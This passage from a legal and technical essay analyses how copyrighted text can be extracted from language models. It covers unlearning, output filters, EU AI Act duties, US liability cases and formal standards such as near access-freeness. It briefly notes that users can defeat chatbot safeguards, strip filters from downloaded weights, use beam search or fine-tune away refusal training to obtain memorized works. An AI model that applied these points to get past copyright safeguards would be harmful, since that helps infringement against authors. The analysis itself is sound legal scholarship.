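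Wei and colleagues tested four versions of a technique for removing memorized news articles from a small Llama 2 model. The most effective version beat a randomly chosen alternative in 66% of comparisons. But it lowered the model's score on factual questions about the removed articles from 40.5 to 28.3, and its score on other articles, which nobody had asked to remove, from 40.6 to 24.7. Another version reduced both scores by about 60%.

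These 2024 results come from one small model, and newer methods may do less damage. Wei and colleagues also warn that no unlearning method can guarantee that the text won't reappear. A developer would therefore have to keep testing.

### Safeguards on downloaded models

An output filter is a separate program that runs on the operator's computers. When a company publishes a model's weights, they don't include the filter. The company can supply one with the weights, but anyone who downloads them can leave the filter out and choose a decoding method, such as beam search, that makes memorized text easier to obtain.

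Refusal training and unlearning change the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets these safeguards too. But further training can undo them. *Apertus* gives this as a reason for dealing with opt-outs before training. For an open-weight model, the more durable safeguards are those that keep the model from memorizing a work, and the developer has to choose them before anyone knows which works it will memorize.

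### Duties under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must include a way to identify and respect opt-outs from text and data mining. Companies must also publish a summary of their training data. Companies that offer open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. Article 53 doesn't mention filters or outputs.

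The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with Article 53. In its copyright chapter, signatories commit to:

- keep and apply a copyright policy
- avoid bypassing paywalls and exclude known piracy sites when collecting web pages
- follow opt-outs, including instructions to crawlers in a site's robots.txt file
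- reduce the risk of infringing outputs
- give rightholders a contact for complaints

The commitment on outputs requires signatories to adopt "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against infringing reproduction of training content. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, if the model is open source, warn against them in the documentation. The commitment applies even if a signatory supplies its model to another company, so a filter that works only in the signatory's own chatbot may not be enough. The code sets no maximum extraction rate and prescribes no test.

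The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, whose model can reproduce *Harry Potter*, refused to sign, so it has made no commitment under the code about outputs. Article 53 still binds xAI and Meta, but they have to show their compliance in other ways.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

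The Act and the code don't replace copyright law. The Act's recitals say that the Commission's AI Office should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work, so a songwriter whose lyrics appear in a chatbot's answers still has to sue. Signing the code doesn't protect a company from such a suit. But safeguards may become more important in court if the CJEU follows Advocate General Szpunar, who would hold Google responsible for some infringing answers if it lacked effective measures against them. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes his opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles.

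### What American law encourages

No American statute requires a developer to filter its model's outputs. But a company without safeguards is in a weaker position on several issues, most importantly fair use. In its 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office concluded that the amount copied may count less against a developer if effective limits stop the model from outputting protected material. The report isn't binding, but Judge Alsup gave weight to Anthropic's filter in *Bartz* for much the same reason.

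Safeguards can also affect damages. A court can normally award up to $30,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A company that knows its chatbot reproduces lyrics and does nothing risks the higher figure. A filter is evidence that the company tried to prevent copying, but it also shows that the company knew about the problem.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) is the most useful precedent for claims over users' infringement. The US Supreme Court treated a file-sharing company's failure to develop filters as one sign that it intended its customers to infringe. But the Court said this failure alone wouldn't make a company liable if its product had substantial lawful uses, as a general-purpose chatbot does.

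A plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely without one. This is harder when a filter already blocks most of the copying, and a defendant may promise to keep its filter rather than risk a broader order.

### The agreement in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Anthropic made such a promise to the music publishers in *Concord*. The publishers had asked Judge Lee to order the company to maintain its safeguards and to stop training new models on their lyrics. She strongly recommended an agreement on the safeguards, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation* (2024), and approved one on 2 January 2025. The *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) contains its terms.

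Under the agreement, Anthropic must keep its safeguards on current models and apply consistent ones to new models and products. It may change them as long as this doesn't materially reduce their effectiveness. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, in whole or in part, Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, either explaining how and when it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it won't. The publishers can ask the court to intervene quickly, and the court can enforce the agreement. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the dispute over training continued.

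The agreement includes no measure of how effective the safeguards were when the parties signed it. Without one, the publishers would find it hard to prove that a later change had made the safeguards materially worse. The parties could have measured effectiveness by agreeing on a set of prompts and running each one several hundred times on every new model.

The publishers have since asked Judge Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied that training was fair use and that its users, not the company, cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). Anthropic's filters somewhat weaken the second argument. A defendant can be liable for its customers'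 infringement if it could control the infringement and profited directly from it, and a working filter is good evidence of control.

Judge Lee's questions suggest that the type of output may matter a lot. At one hearing she said "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. If she treats altered or combined lyrics differently from complete songs, the parties will need to know which types of output the filters catch, because exact matching is much better at catching complete songs than altered ones.

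### Whether a filter cures a copy in the weights

Even if a company's filter stopped every user from seeing a protected lyric, the model's weights would be unchanged. They would still be a copy in Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, because they contain the lyric and the company could obtain it by switching the filter off. Similarly, a publisher that locks a pirated book in a warehouse still has a copy of it. The Munich court's order is consistent with this view.

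A court could instead treat the model and its filter as one system, and assess the product people can use rather than the model file, which only a few engineers can access. An effective filter makes extraction much harder, so the combined system might not count as a copy under Lemley and Cooper's test. Haviv and colleagues' encrypted PDF example supports the same conclusion.

The first answer seems closer to the American statute, which doesn't require that the public be able to reproduce the work from the object. The encrypted PDF is also a poor comparison for a filtered model. Nobody has the key to the PDF, while the company controls its own filter, and if the weights leaked, anyone could run them without the filter.

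In the United States, a filter can support a fair use defence even if the model's weights are a copy, so a company may not need to resolve that question. A developer in Germany can't rely on fair use and would do better to prevent memorization with cleaner data or the goldfish loss. These methods only help with models it hasn't trained yet.

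## What extraction rate, prompting effort or sampling budget could ground liability

No court has set a numerical threshold for liability. Judge Chhabria thought 50 words of a book were too few to matter in Meta's fair use case, and the Munich chamber found a copy in Suno's weights after one match in 176 attempts, but neither presented the figure as a general rule. Cooper and colleagues chose their 0.1% threshold to avoid false positives in research, and they caution that copyright law may need a different one. If someone needs thousands of prompts to reproduce a work once, the practical risk may be fairly small.

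A legal threshold would also have to specify the prompt and the number of attempts, as well as a percentage. The significance of a 1% chance of obtaining a page depends on whether the user typed only the book's title or typed the whole preceding page and tried 500 times.

### Why a low average doesn't defeat one author's claim

Llama 3.1 70B's 96% coverage of *Harry Potter* is for one book, while the same model's 0.6% figure is an average across a whole collection. OpenAI's count of 24 matches in 20 million conversations covers everything that people use a chatbot for.

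Each book has its own copyright, so an author who sues over one book needs only the figure for that book, not the average across the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on 200,000 books of equal length, and the model memorizes 1,000 of them completely and none of the others. Averaged over all the books, the model has memorized 0.5% of the text, yet each of the 1,000 authors can show a complete copy. If the developer adds another 200,000 books and the model memorizes none of them, the average halves, but the 1,000 claims are as strong as before. Learned Hand made a similar point in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1936) when he wrote that plagiarists can't excuse themselves by showing how much of their work they didn't copy.

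The author also doesn't need to show that a large share of the book is extractable. Lemley and Cooper point out that a model can still infringe when only some portions of a work are extractable, as long as those portions contain enough protected expression. But any figure for the extractable share of a book needs a stated probability threshold, because Llama's coverage of *Harry Potter* falls by more than half between the 1% and 50% thresholds.

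Averages matter more in a class action, where a few authors sue on behalf of many. Cooper and colleagues expect their results to complicate such suits, because proving that a model memorized one book does little to show that it memorized another. In the United States, a low rate in ordinary use does little to reduce statutory damages, because courts award them per work, not per copy. A developer faces the same statutory range whether its chatbot reproduced an article once or 10,000 times, although a court may award more within that range for the larger number.

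### Who makes the copy at each level of effort

The developer makes any copy in the weights, but responsibility for an output is less clear and depends partly on what the user did to get it. The last column below is a prediction, because American courts have ruled on few of these situations.

| What the user does | Example | Who most plausibly makes the output copy |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for something else | "American Pie" lyrics from Claude, after a request for a new song | The developer |
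| Names a work and asks for it | GEMA's requests to ChatGPT | The developer in Germany, disputed in the United States |
| Quotes the opening | The *New York Times* exhibits | Disputed |
| Defeats the safeguards | *Harry Potter* from Claude | Probably the user |
| Retrains the model | Book passages from a fine-tuned GPT-4o | Probably the user, unless the copying is accidental |
| Pastes in a text and asks for it back | A poem that the user already has | The user |

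In the United States, direct infringement requires volitional conduct, roughly meaning that the defendant's own act must cause the copying. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal judge in California held that an internet provider didn't directly infringe when its system automatically copied users' posts. *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, the 2008 decision that excused brief buffering, applied a similar idea to the cable company Cablevision's recording service. As Haviv and colleagues summarize it, the customer "presses the button" and the system "automatically obeys commands", so the customer makes the recording.

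Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, now relies on this defence. When the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* sued, Perplexity blamed any infringing answers on "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour by users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). It has since made the same argument against CNN, as Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports. Most AI companies have relied on fair use instead, as Garhart (2026) notes in *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield*.

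The comparison with a recorder is weakest when the user makes a plain request. A Cablevision customer recorded a programme that a television channel was already broadcasting. The court observed that Cablevision had far less control over those recordings than over its video-on-demand service, for which it chose the films in advance. A developer that trains a model on a song and then answers requests for the lyrics looks more like the on-demand service, though it probably never chose that particular song. The Munich court reached a similar result through different reasoning. It held OpenAI liable because the company controlled the system that generates the outputs, as BananaIP's *Chatbots Sing Songs* explains.

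A user's responsibility for an infringing output grows with the effort they put into eliciting it. The legal scholar Michael Goodyear argues in *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that courts should use volition to decide whether the user or the developer caused an infringing output. The clearest case of a responsible user is someone who deliberately tries to make a system infringe or attacks its safeguards. The law professor Sean Pager also expects a user's liability to depend mostly on the particular prompt, but warns that non-adversarial prompts can produce infringing outputs too.

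A user can put in a lot of effort without intending to copy protected text, particularly when fine-tuning. For example, a novelist might train a model on her own books to imitate her style, only for the model to insert a page by someone else. She did not choose or supply that page, but strict liability could still make her an infringer. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, considers this unjust because users have no feasible, general way to check whether an output infringes.

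### Secondary liability after *Cox v. Sony*

If the user makes the copy, the rightholder can try to hold the developer liable for contributing to it. Plaintiffs used to argue that the developer knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. In April 2025, Judge Stein let the newspapers' claims of this kind against OpenAI proceed, partly because the newspapers had alleged "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

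The US Supreme Court rejected that standard on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing copyright. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to infringement.

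Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices, as Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) reports. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but they would also have left open liability for aiding and abetting. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* describes their worry that copyright owners would have little recourse against intermediaries that facilitate large-scale infringement.

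The decision soon affected the AI cases. The *New York Times* dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI, and the music publishers dropped the secondary liability claims against Anthropic that Judge Lee had allowed to proceed in October 2025 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). In August, Stein dismissed the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement, and the newspapers can't bring them again. Ziff Davis may revive its claims over newer models such as GPT-5, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Stein also refused to let the *Times* and the Daily News papers add a new theory about Microsoft's part in training OpenAI's models (Whitford, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded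 AI infringement claims by newspapers*, 2026).

After *Cox*, a high extraction rate is weaker support for a claim of contributory infringement. Showing that a developer knows its chatbot returns a song's lyrics nine times out of ten proves only knowledge, which is no longer enough. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests that publishers could benefit from the decision by arguing that generative AI is meant to produce text indistinguishable from an author's, and that this amounts to inducement. That argument seems weak against a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot has many lawful uses and writing like an author isn't in itself infringement. It would be stronger against a company that fine-tuned a model on one novelist and advertised it as a way to read her books for free.

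*Cox* didn't change vicarious liability, which requires control and direct profit. The appeals court had already ruled for Cox on vicarious liability, and the Supreme Court reviewed only the contributory claim, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A newspaper that can't prove direct profit will therefore have to persuade the court that OpenAI itself makes the copies in ChatGPT's answers. If the court finds that OpenAI lacks the required volition there as well, only the user could be an infringer, and there may be no infringer at all if the newspaper's own staff typed the prompts.

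### When the prompter supplies the text

Haviv and colleagues argue that an extraction experiment should report what the prompter already knew or had, and whether the similarity persists across different prompts. Their argument is strongest when the prompt contains the words the model outputs, and much weaker when the model continues with a page the prompter didn't supply.

A detailed summary is an intermediate case, and the compression measure from earlier can express how much it contributes. If a model that has never encountered a 50-token passage gives each token a probability of 0.3, it takes about 87 bits of added information to pick out the passage. If a summary of the scene raises each probability to 0.5, it takes only 50 more bits, so the summary has supplied 37. If another model produces the passage in 1% of runs after the same summary, it takes fewer than seven more bits, and most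 of the 43-bit difference between the two models must come from the second model's training.

A user who quotes a work in a prompt copies the quoted part, which raises the separate question of whether the prompt itself infringes. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) notes that courts have not yet addressed users who enter protected works as prompts. A newspaper that quotes its own articles does not face this problem, and a reader who quotes a paragraph of a novel would probably have a reasonable fair use defence.

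### Attempts, prices and chance

A court can use the formula for repeated attempts to turn a vague standard such as "easy to extract" into a numerical one. It might rule that a model contains a text if someone has at least a 90% chance of obtaining it within 100 attempts, which requires an extraction probability of about 2.3% per attempt. A passage with a probability of 1% would not qualify, because it has only a 63% chance of appearing within 100 attempts. It would qualify if the rule allowed 230 attempts, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either limit.

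One way to choose a limit is to compare the cost of extraction with the price of the work. A 100,000-word novel has about 133,000 tokens, or nearly 2,700 passages of 50 tokens. The table is based on the assumptions that a company charges $10 per million output tokens and that every passage has the same extraction probability. It excludes the cost of the prompts.

| Extraction probability | Average attempts per passage | Cost of one passage | Cost of the whole novel |
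|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | $0.0006 | $1.48 |
| 10% | 10 | $0.005 | $13 |
| 1% | 100 | $0.05 | $133 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $0.50 | $1,333 |

If the paperback costs $15, extracting the book is cheaper only when each output has more than about a 9% chance of reproducing the passage sought. The true cost is higher, because someone who doesn't own the book can't tell which of 100 outputs is correct. So the comparison supports a developer's argument that few people would use its model to avoid buying a novel. It gives the developer little help with shorter texts. At a probability of 1%, a passage costs five cents to extract, so an 800-word news article of about 21 passages would cost roughly a dollar.

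A limit expressed in money would also change with market prices. If the price per token fell by 90%, the novel with passages at 1% would cost $13 to extract instead of $133, even though the model's weights had not changed. Counting attempts avoids that problem, but the count would still depend on the decoding method.

More attempts also make a coincidental match more likely. This hardly matters for long passages. If an unmemorized passage has a probability of 7 in 10²⁷, 100,000 attempts raise the chance of a match to only 7 in 10²². But if a model would produce a short phrase by chance once in 10,000 attempts, someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it. Testing many works has the same effect. An investigator who tries 500 songs 1,000 times each and reports one match has made 500,000 attempts, and a court should know about all of them.

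### Any extraction, straightforward extraction and ordinary use

The strictest test for developers follows from Cooper and Grimmelmann's view that memorized text is in a model's weights however hard it is to extract. Extracted text would count no matter how many samples it took to produce, provided the match wasn't a coincidence. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, although even 100,000 attempts per passage would yield only about an eighth of the book word for word.

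Under Lemley and Cooper's functional approach, a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They don't set a numerical threshold for this, so a court would have to choose a prompt, a decoding method and a number of attempts. It would be better to choose all three before seeing the results, because either side could otherwise pick the settings that favor it.

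A test based on ordinary use would measure what users actually receive. Sag proposes this standard for fair use, not for deciding whether the weights are a copy. Suppose a chatbot can recite every poem by an obscure poet, but nobody asks for one. Its rate of reproducing the poems in ordinary use is zero. If a popular film then features one of them and thousands of people request it, the rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. It is reasonable for liability for outputs to depend on this rate, because copies start to reach readers only when people request them, but it would be strange for a court to use it to decide whether the weights contain the poem.

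### Comparison with a model trained without the work

A different approach is to compare the model with one that had no access to the work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into near access-freeness, the formal standard that Anchored Decoding satisfies. For each protected work, they assume a "safe" model trained without it. One way to obtain such a model is to remove every item that draws on the work from the training data and train again. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every possible output y,

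p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(y|x).

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the real model produces y after the prompt x, and safe(y|x) is the corresponding probability for the safe model. Adding up both sides over any set of outputs E gives

p(E|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(E|x).

If E is the set of all outputs substantially similar to the work, the real model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce one of them. With k = 0 it is no more likely, and each increase of one in k doubles the limit.

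If the safe model produces a 50-token passage with probability 7 in 10²⁷ and the real model produces it in 1% of runs, the ratio is about 1.4 × 10²⁴, or roughly 2⁸⁰, so the real model can't satisfy the standard for any k below about 80. A model that satisfied it with k = 20 would produce the passage with probability at most about 7 in 10²¹. Vyas and colleagues don't fix a value for k. They think it should depend on the type of work, since a poem and a picture contain different amounts of protected information.

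The standard sensibly does not count copying from the prompt against a model. If someone types "print the following text" and pastes in a poem, the safe model will print it too, so the real model did not need to train on the poem to produce it. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor.

Vyas and colleagues' standard applies only to model outputs. They acknowledge that a model could encode its entire training set in its weights and still meet the standard, as long as it never generated anything similar. A court that regards such weights as a copy would need another test.

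Retraining a large model without one novel would also be very expensive, and each new plaintiff would require another safe model. Vyas and colleagues offer a cheaper method. The developer splits the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. A combined model assigns each possible output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to one. A passage that only one of the two models has memorized normally gets a tiny probability. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests avoiding retraining by checking whether independently developed models that never trained on the plaintiff's work produce similar outputs.

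### Where the comparison fails

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) object that such comparisons are both too strict and too lenient. The comparisons are too strict, they argue, because the law encourages later authors to use the facts and ideas in protected works, and sometimes the expression, for instance in a parody. Near access-freeness limits every output, including lawful ones. If a model learned a historian's discoveries from her book, its answers about them could differ sharply from a safe model's, although nobody needs permission to repeat a discovery. Even a model that always produced the same original story could violate the standard, because the safe models might hardly ever write that story.

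Comparisons with a safe model are too lenient when other works contain the same expression. A safe model trained without a novel might still have learned its best-known pages from reviews and fan sites, in which case both models would reproduce them and the comparison would not detect a problem. Vyas and colleagues' definition requires the developer to remove those sources too, but finding them all is very difficult for a famous book. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that an image generator trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, still produced recognizable images of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. Training only on licensed data evidently doesn't make a model safe enough to serve as the basis for comparison.

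Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann make the more basic legal objection that someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that near access-freeness gives no defence once a similar output has appeared, because the real model did have access to the work. Near access-freeness is useful because it makes such outputs less likely. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* would go further and define infringement as dependence on a particular work. An output could then infringe without resembling any existing work, if the model needed one specific work to produce it, while a close copy might not infringe if the model could have produced it without the original. The paper acknowledges that this departs from current law.

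Cohen also proves that a model can satisfy the mathematical standard and still reproduce protected text word for word. One proof concerns the method of splitting the training data. Suppose that the model trained on the first half always returns a certain children's book when a prompt describes the book's ideas, so every other output has a probability of zero. The model trained on the second half gives the book a tiny but nonzero probability. The method takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, which leaves the book as the only possible output, and rescaling raises its probability to 100%. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because k can vary with the prompt, and for that prompt it is too large to limit copying.

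Another of Cohen's proofs, which applies even when k is the same for every prompt, shows why the sampling budget matters. Suppose the safe model produces random ten-bit strings, each with a probability of 1 in 1,024. With k = 10, the standard allows the real model a probability up to 1,024 times higher, so it can produce a particular string every time. Each answer could then reveal ten bits of the training data. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 4.8 million bits of plain text, so 480,000 answers would reproduce the whole book.

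These models are deliberately contrived, and Cohen thinks near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. But Cohen also describes some experimental evidence of the same weakness. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi tested an image generator with a version of this protection. They prompted it with a training image's original caption, generated many pictures and kept the one closest to the original. This raised the success rate from 0.40% for a single picture to 13.64%. The version they tested differed from Vyas and colleagues' algorithm, so the mathematical guarantee may not have applied.

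### Cohen's clean-room alternative

Cohen's alternative is named after a practice in the computer industry. To make a compatible product without copying, a company gives its engineers a description of what the original does but no access to the original. Any resemblance between the two products then comes from independent work.

Cohen imagines a user working with a model in a clean room, where the training data contains nothing derived from a particular protected work. The user is "β-blameless" if the chance of producing something substantially similar to that work, or to any other work absent from the training data, is at most β. A training method gives clean-room protection if every β-blameless user has at most a small chance, κ, of copying any protected work with the real model. Unlike near access-freeness, this definition covers everything the user does, including a long series of prompts,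 so Cohen's two counterexamples don't defeat it.

Under this definition, a user who asks for a song's lyrics by title is blameless, even if they know the lyrics are protected and want a free copy, because a clean-room model trained without the song couldn't supply them. A user who pastes in a poem and asks for it back isn't blameless, because a clean-room model would return it too. The definition therefore separates text that came from the user from text that came from the model. This distinction is useful for an indemnity, but it doesn't measure the user's intention, which American courts may well consider when they decide who caused an output.

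Cohen proves that differential privacy, a method of training that adds noise, can provide this protection. It limits how much any one training item can affect the finished model, and a parameter ε sets the limit. The data must also be "golden", meaning that no protected work's expression appears in more than one item. If the data draws on N protected works, and one ignores a small additional term, a user's risk of copying is at most about

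κ = e^ε · N · β.

Each work appears in at most one item, so training on it can multiply the chance of copying it by no more than e^ε. Adding up the risks for N works gives the formula. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk would need a β of about 3 in a billion. (Cohen's illustration gives one in a million, which doesn't match the formula.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. The toast is near the low end of that range, and a novelist who wants almost no risk would need a β far below it. The formula is pessimistic, though, because it counts every work as a possible match, even those on unrelated subjects.

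Golden data is a harder obstacle. Cohen considers it feasible for tens of thousands of items but "hopeless" for the initial training of a large model. Nobody can check whether a user is blameless, either. Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule, that the developer should pay damages if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could establish by examining the data. This is a proposal about who should bear the loss, not a reading of existing law. The rule would suit popular novels, which appear many times in web data, but it would leave users to pay when a model memorized a work after a single exposure.

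### Three works under each test

Suppose a model's training data included three protected works, and a model trained without them would give each token in them a probability of 0.3.

- **A lyric** of 200 tokens. The model returns all of it in 90% of runs when someone asks for the song by title.
- **A page of a novel**, 400 tokens long. The model produces it in 1% of runs after the user quotes the preceding paragraph.
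- **A chapter of another novel.** No known prompt produces it, but long stretches appear after someone fine-tunes the model on a different author's books.

| Test | Lyric | Page | Chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any extractability | Copy in the weights | Copy in the weights | Copy in the weights |
| Straightforward extraction | Copy in the weights | Uncertain | Probably no copy |
| Ordinary use | Serious if people request the song | Minor, since few people type the paragraph | Negligible |
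| Near access-freeness | Fails unless k is at least 347 | Fails unless k is at least 688 | The original model may pass, but the fine-tuned one fails |
| Clean-room protection | Fails if the permitted risk is below 90% | Fails if the permitted risk is below 1% | Doesn't cover users who retrain the model |
| Who makes the output copy in the United States? | Probably the developer | Disputed | Probably the user, unless it is accidental |

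The lyric is the easiest case for a rightholder to win. The developer could avoid liability only under the ordinary-use test, and only if almost nobody requests the song.

The page needs a higher k than the lyric, even though it appears far less often, because it is twice as long. Near access-freeness measures how much training on a work raised the model's probability of reproducing it, not how easily someone can extract it. A court interested in ease of extraction would have to decide whether the 1% probability, or about 100 attempts, is too low to count. The developer's position becomes much weaker if beam search finds the page on the first attempt. The Munich chamber would probably find a copy either way, since its estimated success rates for two of the Suno songs were below 1%.

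The tests' results differ most for the chapter. Cooper and Grimmelmann would say the original weights already contained it. Lemley and Cooper would probably say retraining a model is too much effort for the text to count as a copy, unless someone later found a short prompt that produced the chapter from the original model.
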